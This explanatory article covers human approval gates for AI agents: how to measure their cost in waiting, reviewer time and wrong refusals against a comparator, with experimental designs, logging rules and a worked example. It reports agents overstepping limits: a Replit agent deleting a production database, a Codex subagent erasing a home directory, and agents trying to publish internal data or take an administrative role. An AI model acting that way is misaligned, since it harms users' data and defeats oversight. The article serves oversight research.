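# Human approval gates for AI agents: how to measure their cost in throughput and state their price

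## What an approval gate is and what its price consists of

An approval gate is a point at which an AI agent must stop until a person approves or refuses its next step. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 agent systems in production use as of April 2026 and found approval gates in 15. Companies install them because agents act on real files, databases and bank accounts, and some of those actions do damage. Gates also have costs, because the agent sits idle while its request waits, someone has to read the request, and that person occasionally refuses a harmless and necessary step. A gate is worth having if these costs are smaller than the damage it prevents, and an organisation can measure both.

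An agent here is a language model running in a loop. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest form of this loop, in which the model receives a view of the current state, decides on an action, carries it out through a tool, observes the result and updates its plan. The loop repeats until the task is done or the run reaches a limit on steps, time or spending. A tool is any outside system that the model can operate. The Model Context Protocol (2025), a standard for connecting models to other software, gives querying a database and performing a computation as examples. A tool call is a single use of a tool with the details specified, such as running a particular command or paying a particular sum to a particular account.

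A task is a piece of work given to an agent, such as a bug to fix or an invoice to process. A batch is a fixed set of tasks given to one or more agents and measured as a whole. Single tasks are a poor guide to a gate's cost because one may need no approvals and the next may need nine.

### One request from proposal to decision

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that shows most of what can go right or wrong at a gate. A developer asks a coding agent to remove old build files and compile the project again. The agent proposes the command `make clean && make`, which looks routine and usually is. Its effect depends on the project's Makefile, a file that specifies what "clean" deletes. The command deletes only the build output folder in one of the paper's two workspaces, but it deletes the source code and the repository's history in the other.

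An approval gate adds a check before a tool call that would otherwise run at once. The software around the model compares the call with a policy, which lists the tools or patterns that need a person's consent. According to LangChain's *Human in the loop*, the documentation for a toolkit for building agents, the run halts after a match, and the system saves its state so that it can resume much later. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), a design for company software, specifies that the saved record includes the tool's name, its parameters and an assessment of the risk. The record needs the exact parameters because the action that runs after approval has to be the one the person read.

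Then the request waits for its reviewer, who may be away. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a guide for developers on its cloud platform, includes sample code that holds an expense payment for up to seven days. Other samples in the guide send a reminder after four hours and pass the request to a manager after twenty-four. LangChain lets the reviewer approve a proposed action as it stands, edit its details, or reject it with a reason. After an approval, the tool runs and the agent receives the output. A rejection stops the tool from running and gives the agent the reason, so it can look for another way.

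A careful reviewer of `make clean && make` opens the Makefile before answering, because the command is identical in the two workspaces. This takes longer than reading the command. Refusing it stops a harmful action in the workspace with the destructive Makefile, but in the other workspace it is a wrong refusal, meaning that the gate has stopped a harmless action that the task needed. Reviewers often have less information than they need. According to Wang and colleagues, most approval prompts in production show the raw command on a single line.

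### What a gate can hold, and when

The most common gates cover single actions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can request approval before each shell command, and ChatGPT Actions can do so before each call to an outside service. Wang and colleagues estimate that asking Claude Code to reorganise a login module can trigger dozens of approval prompts. Some designs therefore bundle related actions into one prompt.

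A gate on plans requires one approval, before the work begins. In the plan mode that Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes, Claude Code reads files, explores the project and writes a proposal, and in most sessions it cannot edit the source until the user accepts. This interrupts the user less often, but the user approves only the plan, not the commands that will carry it out. The plan "Rebuild the project" would read the same in both of Wu's workspaces. People do seem to review plans more carefully than single actions. Claude Code users approve 97% of prompts for single actions but reject 39% of plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

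A gate on finished output comes after the agent finishes its work but before that work takes effect. Devin, another coding agent, has one checkpoint for the plan and another for the pull request, the completed change submitted for inclusion in the project. The agent has little left to do by then, so waiting for approval delays less of its work. A refusal wastes more work, because it can send back the whole task, and the gate doesn't protect against anything the agent did along the way.

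All of these hold something back until a person has answered. Zhou and colleagues distinguish approval before execution from review after it, in which the agent acts and a person then inspects the result. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook, combines the two in a three-tier scheme. Searches and other reading go ahead without notice. Changing a file or sending an email also goes ahead, but the system notifies the user, who can undo it. Deleting data, sending money and publishing wait for consent. Email's place in the second tier is doubtful, since nobody can undo a message that its recipient has read. Later review avoids the wait, but it is a fair substitute for a gate only where the action can be undone.

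Some systems let a person or a program undo more of an agent's actions. The file system YoloFS has the agent work on a staging copy and holds its changes until a person has reviewed them. Caper, which Wu and colleagues built and compare with YoloFS, runs each command in a sealed container and restores the earlier state if an automated check rejects the effects. They had to cut the container off from the network because restoring the earlier state can't bring back data that has already left.

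*Agent-First Tool API* also describes an intermediate form, which it calls non-blocking approval. The action waits, but the agent is told that its request is pending and continues with other parts of the task. The time lost is then only the part of the delay that the agent cannot fill with other work, which is the whole delay if every remaining step depends on the pending action.

### The two sides of the account

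Response time is the time from an agent's approval request to the moment it can resume. Computer processing accounts for little of it. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a paper on robots controlled by language models, considers actions that need cryptographic signatures from several supervisors. Even there, the supervisors may cause most of the delay, and the paper recommends recording machine processing and approval waiting separately. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that agents at Anthropic spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for human input, which includes more than approvals.

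Reviewer time is the minutes a person spends reading a request and deciding on it, excluding the time the request waits unseen. Response time already includes those minutes, so adding the two to get elapsed time would count them twice. They are still separate losses, because the agent sits idle during the response time, while reviewer time comes out of a person's working day. A company can trade one for the other. For example, it can pay a reviewer to do nothing but watch for requests, which will cut response time to little more than the time spent reading.

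Wrong refusals are harder to count, because somebody has to establish afterwards that the action was harmless and that the task needed it. Wu and colleagues avoided this problem in one of their tests by giving each dangerous task a safe twin with the same files, request and command but harmless code behind it, so that any block of a twin is an error. *Parallax* (2026), a proposal for a security architecture, treats such errors as the most consequential cost in practice, since people switch off a safety layer that keeps interrupting legitimate work. The argument concerns automated checks, but it seems to apply to human ones as well. *Parallax* also lists engineering effort among the costs, though this will not appear in the records of a batch.

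The benefit of a gate is that it stops harmful actions. Whether an action is harmful depends on the task; deleting a folder, for example, does damage if the task did not call for it. Anthropic describes two cases from its own offices. In one, an upload to an internal drive failed and the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. In the other, a user wanted read-only access to billing and the agent tried to use a role with full administrative control. An automated reviewer, a model or rule that allows or blocks an agent's action without asking a person, stopped both. A human gate is meant to stop the same kinds of requests. If nothing stops them, the loss can be large. In July 2025 Replit's coding agent deleted a production database, and Wang and colleagues trace the incident to settings that gave it write access to live data during a development task.

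A gate's catch rate is the share of the harmful actions sent to it that it stops. This rate is hard to estimate reliably from real traffic, because harmful requests are rare and those that get through may go unnoticed. The usual remedy is the planted error, a known harmful request that experimenters insert among the real ones and never execute. Even a gate with a perfect catch rate can't stop harmful actions that the policy doesn't send to it.

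A gate's cost is measured in minutes and lost tasks and its benefit in averted damage, so the two cannot be compared directly. The break-even value links them by giving the damage an average stopped error would have to cause for the gate to justify its cost. A price statement reports what a gate costs and what it stops, both relative to a named comparator, with the uncertainty of each.

### Why the price needs a comparator

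The comparator is the arrangement with which the gate is compared, which may be no gate, a narrower gate or an automated reviewer. Every entry in the gate's price is a difference between two ways of running the same work. Suppose a gate stops four harmful actions in a month, and an automated reviewer would have stopped three of them. The gate then stops four more harmful actions than having no gate, but only one more than the automated reviewer, for nearly the same added waiting. Both figures are correct, so a statement of the price has to include the comparator.

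*READY or Not* (2026), by researchers at Scale AI and two universities, presents a framework for deciding whether an agent is fit for deployment. For a given agent and workflow, the framework compares candidate oversight policies by measuring the reliability and operating cost of the combined human and machine system. It selects the cheapest policy that meets a reliability target, then tests that choice on held-out cases.

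The most useful comparator is whatever would replace the gate, which is often another kind of check. The Model Context Protocol (2026) recommends that a person always be able to deny a tool call, but leaves the form of the interaction to each product. Current versions of Anthropic's Claude Code start most interactive sessions with an automated reviewer on. A Claude Code team that gives up manual approval will probably end up with that reviewer, so pricing manual approval against no gate would make it look better than it is.

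Anyone making the comparison also has to state whether they are measuring latency, the time one task takes from start to finish, or throughput, the number of tasks correctly finished per hour. If an agent works on a task for 30 minutes and then waits 30 minutes for approval, the wait doubles latency to an hour. If the agent can do nothing else meanwhile, throughput also halves, from two tasks an hour to one. If the same machine can work on another task during the wait, throughput stays at two. Latency matters to someone waiting for one urgent repair, and throughput to someone clearing a backlog. Wrong refusals can lower throughput even without a wait, because a task that the agent abandons after a refusal never counts as finished.

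When several agents share one reviewer, the two losses are linked. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) gives an example in which two coding agents have both paused for the same person. One is building a daily sales report and needs to know which time zone defines a business day. The agents are asking questions, but requests for approval queue in the same way. The second agent waits for the first one's answer as well as its own. If requests arrive faster than the reviewer can handle them, the reviewer's speed limits how fast the whole batch gets done, and adding agents only lengthens the queue.

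### The worked example

This invented example uses round numbers to make the arithmetic easy to check by hand. A company gives a batch of tasks to a group of identical agents. The gate holds individual actions for approval, and an agent waiting for an answer does nothing else.

| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Tasks in the batch | 200 |
| Agents working in parallel | 10 |
| Agent work per task, without waiting | 20 minutes |
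| Approval requests per task, on average | 1.5 |
| Approval requests in all | 300 |
| Reviewers | 1 |
| Reviewer time per request | 1 minute |
| Harmful requests among the 300 | 6 |

The reviewer does not know that six of the requests are harmful, or which six. The table leaves out three quantities because they are results the company has to measure: how long requests wait before the reviewer sees them, how many of the six harmful requests the reviewer stops, and how many of the other 294 the reviewer refuses by mistake.

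## Running the same tasks with and without the gate

To measure a gate's price, a company runs the same work in two arms, one with the gate and one with a comparator, and subtracts one result from the other. It first chooses the comparator, then fixes the tasks and the test for whether a task is finished, and then chooses a design that keeps the arms from affecting each other. It assigns work to the arms at random and repeats the runs, because an agent rarely does a task the same way twice. Before the first run, it writes down which outcomes will count.

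### The comparator and the tasks

The choice of baseline comes first because it can determine whether a gate appears to save time or add it. In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), 48 people supervised simulated agents, and nearly every trial contained an error that the person had to find and fix. Compared with a single check at the end, adding checks partway through a task cut the average completion time from 265 seconds to 229, or 13.5%. The extra checks cut the time by about 29% when the error came early but added 4.5% when it came late. They would probably add time in a batch where most tasks go right.

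The choice of tasks can matter just as much. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested an automated reviewer that compares every tool call with formal rules. In one set of tests, the reviewer could not let agents change any data. The share of legitimate tasks that agents finished fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. In the telecom part of the same test, where tasks rarely require changes, it stayed at about 75%. A company that had tried only telecom tasks would have concluded that the restriction did not reduce task completion. The batch should therefore have the same mix of work that the gate will handle in practice. Each task should also start from the same files and data in both arms.

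Both arms need the same definition of "finished", preferably one that a program can check without knowing which arm a run came from. Damage needs a separate score, because an agent can pay the right invoice and delete the ledger in the same run. Some runs fail for reasons unrelated to the agent. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), for example, excludes runs that ended because credit ran out or the sandbox died. In a gate experiment, however, a run that timed out waiting for a reviewer may look like a technical fault in the logs, but the gate caused the timeout, so the run should count as an unfinished task.

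### Four designs

| Design | How it works | Where it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same tasks in both arms | Agents do every task under each arrangement | Tasks that can restart from a saved state | A reviewer who meets a task twice remembers it |
| Different people per arm | Each reviewer works under one arrangement | Comparing two kinds of human review | Differences between people blur the result |
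| Alternating periods | Everyone switches between arrangements, for example each half-day | Agents that share reviewers | Few switches, and effects that outlast them |
| Recording only | Software notes what the gate would have decided, and every action runs | Trying out a gate before installing it | No waiting or refusals to observe |

Using the same tasks in both arms removes differences in difficulty. For *MasDrift*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 600 office tasks in which the user had reserved some actions, such as issuing a payment, for later approval. They ran teams of agents on these tasks with no defence and with each of two automated permission checks, for 90,000 runs in all. The check that compared each call with the user's original request lowered task completion by 1.6 percentage points, and the check that passed permissions down from agent to agent lowered it by up to 36.3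 points. Because the tasks, tools and models matched, Xu and colleagues could attribute these losses to the checks.

In that experiment, the software automatically approved every action that needed confirmation, so no person reviewed anything. Xu and colleagues also replayed the runs with every confirmation refused, but a replay follows actions the agent has already taken, so it can't show what the agent would have tried after a refusal. To measure how much its own gate reduces throughput, a company needs real reviewers in the gated arm.

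If the same people review in both arms, they may remember a task from the first time they saw it. In their study of checks, Zhou and colleagues kept the same people in both arms but changed the task details, so someone who had supervised an order for office supplies then supervised one for fitness equipment. They also varied which arm came first and included one trial without an error so that people would not learn to expect one every time.

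Alternatively, each arm can use different people. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) reports a study in which 80 volunteers were split evenly among four approval screens and made 12 decisions each. Using separate groups suits comparisons where practice with one arrangement would change behaviour under the other. It requires more people, because a few careless reviewers in one arm can shift its average. One person's 12 decisions also tend to resemble each other, so the study's 960 decisions are not independent observations.

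### When the arms share a reviewer

A company with fewer reviewers than agents can't simply split its agents into two groups to compare gates. Suppose the company in the worked example compares its gate with a narrower one that sends a third as many requests. If all ten agents used the same gate, the reviewer would get 300 requests under the full gate and 100 under the narrower one. If five agents work under each gate at the same time, the reviewer gets 150 plus 50, or 200, in one queue. Agents under the full gate then wait less than they would if all ten used it, and agents under the narrower gate wait more, so the measured difference in waiting is too small.

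The same problem arises when the comparison group has no gate. The five gated agents would have the reviewer to themselves, whereas in normal use ten agents would share that person, so the measured wait would be too short.

Statisticians call this interference, meaning that one unit's result depends on which arm the others are in. *Operational Dosage* (2024) describes it in services with limited staff, where the people in an experiment compete for the same capacity. In a simulation in *Causal Message Passing for Experiments with Unknown and General Network Interference* (2023), doubling the speed of some servers drew work away from the rest, so the unmodified servers were affected too. Ordinary split tests give biased results for the same reason when both arms send traffic through the same network, according to *Unbiased Experiments in Congested Networks* (2021), which proposes alternating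 periods as a remedy.

In an alternating design, also known as a switchback, all ten agents work under the gate for one half-day and under the comparator for another, with a coin toss deciding which. The reviewer therefore handles only one arrangement at a time. But one period can affect the next, which is called carryover. Requests may still be in the queue at the switch, and a reviewer who has read 150 of them by lunch may be less careful in the afternoon. *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (2022) shows that without carryover, the error shrinks with the square root of the number of periods, so halving it takes four times as many. If the experiment ignores carryover of the kind in the paper's model, the error shrinks no faster than the cube root, and halving it takes at least eight times as many.

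The paper's remedy is to discard the observations just after each switch. In the worked example, the company could discard data until the reviewer has cleared the requests left from the previous half-day. Longer periods waste a smaller share of the data but leave fewer switches, a trade-off that *Spectral Design of Random-Duration Switchbacks* (2026) treats as central to the design. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) adds that these experiments can yield many observations from few independent assignments. For example, a five-day week of half-days has only ten assignments, even if the company processes a thousand requests that week.

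### Recording decisions without holding anything

Engineers often try a new check in shadow mode, where it records its decisions but lets every action run. This takes little effort, uses real tasks, and exposes the check's mistakes before they do harm. In *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026), a rule meant to catch fabricated text raised a false alarm on its first day because about ten legitimate sources repeated the same star-rating field. The developers fixed the rule that day, and it raised no alarms in the next 26 days. A run with no alarms is good evidence that false alarms are rare, but it doesn't measure the catch rate.

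A shadow trial can also show that a check isn't worth installing. *Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime* (2026) describes a checker that flagged 518 cases as blocked or risky. Only 2 of those flags were correct, and the developers did not let the checker block anything.

Such a figure is meaningful only once someone has established the right answers. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) points out that a shadow policy's disagreements with the policy in force are not necessarily errors, because either policy may be wrong. Shadow-mode logs can also mislead. *ToolContractGate* (2026) put 45 test cases through a gate in shadow mode, and the gate marked 32 for blocking or review while all 45 ran. Because the gate blocked nothing, its count of zero blocked harmless calls doesn't measure its accuracy.

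Shadow mode counts the requests that the policy would have sent to a human reviewer. If someone reviews those requests later, it also gives an estimate of how long reviews take and how often the reviewer would have refused. The agent never stops, so shadow mode can't measure waiting time or the work that agents lose after a refusal. The reviewer may also read less carefully, knowing that the action has already run.

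### A sandbox for the arm without a gate

In an arm without a gate, actions the gate would have stopped go ahead. All six harmful requests in the worked example would run. Xu and colleagues describe a July 2026 case in which a user told OpenAI's coding agent Codex to clean up one project folder, and a subordinate agent deleted most of the user's home directory. OpenAI confirmed the behaviour and traced it to an agent that had full access to the file system, although the user's request had never authorised that access.

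The ungated arm should therefore run in a sandbox, an isolated environment with copies of the files, dummy accounts and no connection to the outside world. The gated arm should run in an identical sandbox. If it ran on live systems, a difference between the arms might come from a slower network or a missing tool rather than the gate. The sandbox also lets the experimenters see what each harmful action would have done, and it restores the same starting state before every run. Even in the sandbox, the software doesn't execute planted errors and only records that they would have gone through.

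Shadow mode carries the same danger on live systems if it means switching off an existing gate to record its decisions, but recording adds no risk if agents already work without a gate.

### Random assignment and repeated runs

Random assignment keeps anyone from giving the easier work to one arm, even by accident. If each arm has its own reviewers, the experimenters randomly assign reviewers to arms. If the arms alternate, they randomly assign half-days instead. If every task runs in both arms, they randomise the order of the runs, because a provider may update its model or its servers may slow down during the experiment.

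Each task then needs several runs in each arm. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times on the same 500 tasks under each of 12 set-ups. The share of tasks solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst of the ten runs, depending on the set-up. The variation remained even at a temperature of zero, the setting that makes a model's choice of words least random. Pairs of runs often diverged within the first few per cent of their text and went on to different solutions. On a batch of 200 tasks, that range is 4 to 12 tasks, and the share solved will usually vary more in a smaller batch. If a single pair of runs shows five fewer finished tasks with the gate, the gate may not have caused any of the difference.

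Results on individual tasks are even less stable. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five runs of one agent on 32 test points. The agent passed 15 in every run, failed one in every run, and passed the other 16 in some runs and failed them in others. Its overall score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) compares agent configurations on four tasks. Differences between repeated runs of the same configuration accounted for 53.9% of the variation in scores, more than differences between configurations did.

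This makes it risky to explain why a particular task succeeded in one arm and failed in the other. In *HAS-Bench*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave a simulated human a larger part in coding and research tasks. Average success rose; 27 tasks went from failure to success and 13 went the other way. They ran each task once per setting, so some of the 40 reversals may be chance. Sankar and colleagues could check for this in their own data. For one model, 43 tasks succeeded when the guard refused without explanation and failed when it gave a reason. In 35 of them, the guard never refused the agent in the arm with reasons, so the reasons can't have caused the failure.

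Running a set of 200 tasks three times gives a more precise estimate for each task, but the sample is still 200 tasks. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) averages the attempts at each task first and then averages over the tasks. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) makes a similar correction for groups of related questions, where treating every answer as independent can make the result look more certain than it is.

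Repeating the gated arm costs much more than repeating the ungated arm, which needs no reviewer and costs only the computing. In the worked example, one gated pass takes 300 minutes of reviewer time, so three passes take 15 hours. A reviewer who does all three will start to recognise the requests, which the company can avoid by using a new reviewer for each pass.

### What happens after a refusal

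After a refusal, the gated run diverges from the ungated one. The agent may try again, look for another way or give up, depending partly on its instructions. *AC4A* (2026), an access-control system for agents, has one setting in which the agent asks the user for the missing permission and another in which it suggests a way round the blocked resource. The same refusal leads to different requests in each setting, so the gated and ungated runs can't be matched request by request after the first refusal and need to be compared by whole task.

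The wording of a refusal also changes the number of requests. Sankar and colleagues ran the same tasks with a guard that only reported that a call had not run, and with one that also named the broken rule and gave a hint. With the first guard, one small model kept retrying and made 271 blocked calls for 141 distinct actions. With the second, it made 144 for 104. Counting each blocked call as a separate catch would make the less helpful guard look almost twice as protective. Counting distinct actions avoids this.

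Task success also changed, though less clearly. The agents finished 72.7% of tasks without a guard, 68.9% with a guard that refused without giving reasons, and 70.9% with one that gave reasons. In a batch of 200, that would mean about eight fewer finished tasks without reasons and four fewer with them. The difference between the two kinds of refusal could be chance, but an experimenter should still fix the wording of refusals before the first run and report it with the price.

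### Writing down the outcomes first

A gate experiment produces many numbers, and someone who wants to keep or remove the gate can usually find one that supports their position. Listing the outcomes in advance prevents this. For each run, the list should include whether the agent finished the task, how long the run took, how many requests the agent made and how many minutes the reviewer spent. It should also include the harmful actions that went through, the harmless ones that the reviewer refused, and the rules for discarding data. In *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, the developers fixed their discard rules before reading any results, including what to do about a day when the host machine shut down.

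To show that a gate doesn't reduce task completion, the company also has to state how large a loss it would tolerate, because failing to find a difference doesn't show that none exists. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, registered outcomes, exclusions and analyses in advance but set no such margin, and so does not claim that the arrangements were equally good at getting the required work done.

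### Yan's experiment

Yan recruited US residents from outside the software industry on 4 and 5 August 2026. The study received 121 complete submissions and analysed the 113 that remained after the registered exclusions. Each person supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and messages. The session, including questionnaires before and after, averaged about 11 minutes. The assistant proposed 18 scripted actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven went beyond the tasks and included buying a $25 lounge pass, deleting an old timesheet and reading private messages.

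In one group, 34 people approved or refused every action. In another, 44 people worked with an automated reviewer, which let eight actions run and sent ten to the person. The remaining 35 people first wrote standing rules for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. Each rule allowed the assistant to act, required it to ask first or forbade the action. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

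People who approved every action stopped 59.6% of the unwanted ones, compared with 53.9% under automated review and 39.6% (97 of 245) under standing rules. After adjustment for the particular actions and their order, the rate under standing rules was 20.1 percentage points lower than under approval of every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points lower than under automated review (3.2 to 25.8). After Yan corrected for multiple comparisons, only the difference between standing rules and approval of every action remained statistically significant.

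People set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask first", which left the decision until the assistant proposed an action. When it asked about an unwanted action, they approved it 66.8% of the time. The approval rate for unwanted actions was 40.3% among people who were asked about every action and 46.1% under automated review. These rates aren't strictly comparable, because people with standing rules saw only the actions their own rules sent back to them.

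Standing rules reduced the prompts from 18 to an average of 10.9, a ratio of 0.605 (interval 0.553 to 0.662), but saved little time. People spent an average of 142.1 seconds when approving everything and 128.8 seconds with standing rules, including the time to write them. The adjusted saving was 12.9 seconds (interval from a saving of 46.3 seconds to a loss of 20.6 seconds). Automated review took 120.0 seconds and 10 prompts.

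### A price from the raw means

We can roughly estimate the price of approving every action, relative to automated review, from these results. The averages below are per person for one simulated day.

| | Approval of every action | Automated review | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted actions stopped, of 7 | 4.2 | 3.8 | 0.4 more |
| Required actions completed, of 11 | 10.4 | 10.7 | 0.3 fewer |
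| Prompts | 18 | 10 | 8 more |
| Time spent by the person | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 22 seconds more |

The differences come from subtracting Yan's raw means. Yan's paper does not make this calculation and gives no interval for this pair of arms. Dividing by the 0.4 gives about 55 more seconds, 20 more prompts and three-quarters of a required action lost for each additional unwanted action stopped.

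The difference of 0.4, or 5.7 percentage points, may well be due to chance. In the comparison of standing rules with automated review, which had groups of similar size, the interval extends more than 11 points either side of the estimate. The study's design also makes it doubtful that the extra prompts caused the difference. A model made the automated reviewer's decisions before the study, and they were the same for every participant. It sent all seven unwanted actions to the person, so people in both arms answered prompts about the same seven. The eight additional prompts in the approve-everything arm all concerned required actions, so refusing any of them was a mistake. They could have reduced unwanted actions only by making people stricter about the other prompts.

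The eight extra prompts were also quick to answer, adding 22 seconds in total, or under three seconds each. The ten prompts under automated review took about 12 seconds each. Multiplying the number of prompts by an average time would therefore overstate the time a company saves by removing the easy ones.

An automated reviewer at work would presumably miss some unwanted actions. That would make approval of everything look better than it does here.

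Late recruitment weakens some of Yan's comparisons but not this one. After the first 100 submissions, Yan assigned all new participants to standing rules, so that arm grew from 16 people to 35 and was no longer fully randomized. The result is similar among the original 94 participants, where standing rules stopped 25.0 points less than approval of everything (interval 9.8 to 40.2). The other two arms were already complete, so the price in the table comes entirely from people assigned at random.

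Yan had no arm without a gate, but the actions were scripted, so all 18 would have run in one. Compared with that, requiring approval for every action stopped 4.2 unwanted actions. It took 142 seconds and 18 prompts, and also stopped about 0.6 of a required action. That is 34 seconds for each unwanted action stopped, versus 55 seconds when the comparison is with automated review.

The price has other limits. The script moved on to the next action whatever the person answered, so a wrong refusal lost one action and never a whole task. Participants watched the screen throughout, so the times include no waiting for a reviewer who is busy or away. No real money or data was at risk. The count also gives every unwanted action the same weight, although 30 of the 34 people who approved everything let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, and only 7 let it announce publicly that they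 were travelling.

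## Recording how long agents wait

Unlike Yan's participants, a reviewer at work has other things to do, and an agent may wait much longer for someone to notice a request than for that person to read it. To separate these delays, a company has to record several timestamps for each request. It also has to set rules for counting waits, because the same records can yield very different averages.

### The event log

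An event log records what happened to each request and when. Five timestamps are enough to measure response time and its parts. The times below are from a typical request in the worked example.

| Event | Time | What it marks |
|---|---|---|
| Request raised | 10:00 | The agent stops and asks for approval |
| Notice shown | 10:06 | The request first appears on a screen the reviewer is using |
| Request opened | 10:08 | The reviewer opens the details |
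| Decision made | 10:09 | The reviewer approves, edits or refuses |
| Agent resumed | 10:10 | The agent starts its next step |

The notice time is the easiest to get wrong. Messaging software usually records when it delivered a notice, but a reviewer whose phone is locked may not see it until later. All five times should also come from one clock. If the reviewer's laptop records the opening time, the server records the decision time and the laptop's clock is 30 seconds slow, one minute of reading will appear in the log as a minute and a half.

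The log also needs to record the reviewer's identity, the exact action and the evidence on the screen. Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Commits*, point out that a log entry of "Alice approved" doesn't identify which version of the work the approval covered. Their design for approving irreversible actions saves the reviewer's identity and credentials, the version of the policy in force, the timestamps and a snapshot of the evidence. These records are meant to let software verify an approval before acting on it, but pricing a gate requires the same details. To judge later whether a refusal of `make clean && make` was wrong, one has to know whether the reviewer saw the Makefile or only the command. A snapshot can't capture evidence that the reviewer found elsewhere, such as a file opened in another program.

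Another field should record who or what made the decision. In the design by Bindschaedler and colleagues, a decision can come from a person, an automation rule or the reuse of an earlier decision on equivalent material. Decisions made without a person take almost no time, so they lower the average response time even if the reviewer is no faster. If rules instantly answered 100 of the 300 requests in the worked example, the average would fall from 10 minutes to 6.7.

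Working out afterwards who acted is harder than recording it at the time. *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), a note from the evaluation group METR, estimates people's working time from the messages they typed. It warns that when one agent starts another, the first agent's messages can look like a person's. A spot check of 100 messages from the most advanced user found no obvious mistakes, but recording the sender avoids the problem.

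### The four parts of response time

The five timestamps divide response time into four parts, each with its own remedies. The averages below are invented for the worked example.

| Part | From | To | Average | What shortens it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen | Request raised | Notice shown | 6 minutes | Better alerts, or a reviewer on duty |
| Queued | Notice shown | Request opened | 2 minutes | More reviewers, or fewer requests |
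| Reading | Request opened | Decision made | 1 minute | Clearer evidence |
| Resuming | Decision made | Agent resumed | 1 minute | Faster software |

In the example, the reviewer checks the list of requests every 12 minutes, so a request goes unseen for an average of six minutes. The reviewer finds about five requests each time and spends a minute on each, so requests wait between zero and four minutes for their turn, or two on average. The agents' software checks for answers every two minutes, which adds an average of one minute after the decision. The average total is 10 minutes, of which only one is reviewer time.

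Hiring a second reviewer who looked at the list at the same times would cut the queue to under a minute, but requests would still wait six minutes before anyone saw them. Having the software check for answers every ten seconds would save almost a minute per request without taking more of anyone's attention. A manager who saw only the 10-minute average might well hire the second reviewer.

Queued time can mean the reviewer is handling earlier requests, or has seen the notice and is finishing something else. The log can separate these cases by showing whether the reviewer had another request open. The order of the queue also affects how long urgent requests wait. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, quotes an engineer who compares agents to children asking for help. One wants a juice box opened and another has a bleeding finger, but they sound equally alarmed. If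 each request includes a risk level and the amount of work it is holding up, the reviewer can take the urgent ones first.

A company should be careful about reducing reading time. If a reviewer approves everything in three seconds, the gate appears to add little delay, but the company would have to plant errors to find out how few it catches. Showing the Makefile beside the command is a safer way to save time, because the reviewer no longer has to look for it. An unusually long reading time may only mean that the reviewer opened the request and walked away. The software can check for this by recording when the reviewer switches to another window.

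### Counting rules that change the result

Suppose three of the 300 requests arrive as the reviewer leaves for the evening, and each waits an extra 15 hours. This adds 2,700 minutes in total, which raises the average response time from 10 minutes to 19. If the company counts only working hours, the average stays at 10. Clock time is right if the agents would otherwise have worked through the night, but working hours make more sense if the company runs them only during the day. The company should choose which to use before the first run and report both figures if they differ much.

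The median, the wait that half the requests exceed, would barely change in either case. It describes what a user usually experiences, but it can't give the total time lost. The company can calculate that from the mean: 300 requests with a mean wait of 10 minutes add up to 50 hours of agent time. It should also report the longest waits separately. The 95th percentile, which one request in twenty exceeds, is a common choice for long waits, but the three overnight requests would hardly affect it because they are only 1% of the total.

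Some requests never get an answer because the user closes the session, the request expires or the experiment ends. Leaving them out tends to remove the longest waits and make the gate look faster than it is. Survival analysis, a set of methods from medical research for studies that end while some patients are still alive, counts a request abandoned after two hours as a wait of at least two hours. The log should keep expired requests separate from refusals, since nobody decided whether to allow the action.

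Adding up response times double-counts the minutes when requests overlap. Suppose an agent raises one request at 10:00 and another at 10:04, then resumes the first piece of work at 10:10 and the second at 10:14. The response times add up to 20 minutes, but only 14 minutes have passed. If the agent spent five of those 14 minutes on another part of the task, it lost nine minutes.

In *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*, Blahunka (2026) avoided double counting by assigning each second of a night's work to one category. When two tool calls overlapped, the time counted toward the more demanding one, with a full run of the app's interface tests ranked highest. Time during a turn without a tool call counted as the model's time, and time between turns counted as idle. An agent sorted the time using transcripts and estimated that about 10% of it would be in the wrong category.

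A similar rule for an approval gate would count a second as waiting only if a request was open and neither the model nor any tool was working. This gives nine minutes of waiting in the example above. A rule that counted every second with a request open would give 14 minutes from the same log.

### Waiting for something other than approval

Agents also stop when they finish, when an instruction is unclear or when they need a password. Removing the approval gate would not shorten those stops, so the log should record the reason for every stop.

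Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to classify the reasons for stopping in a sample of 500,000 completed Claude Code turns. A turn here runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

| Common reason for stopping | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
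| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval or confirmation before acting | 11% |

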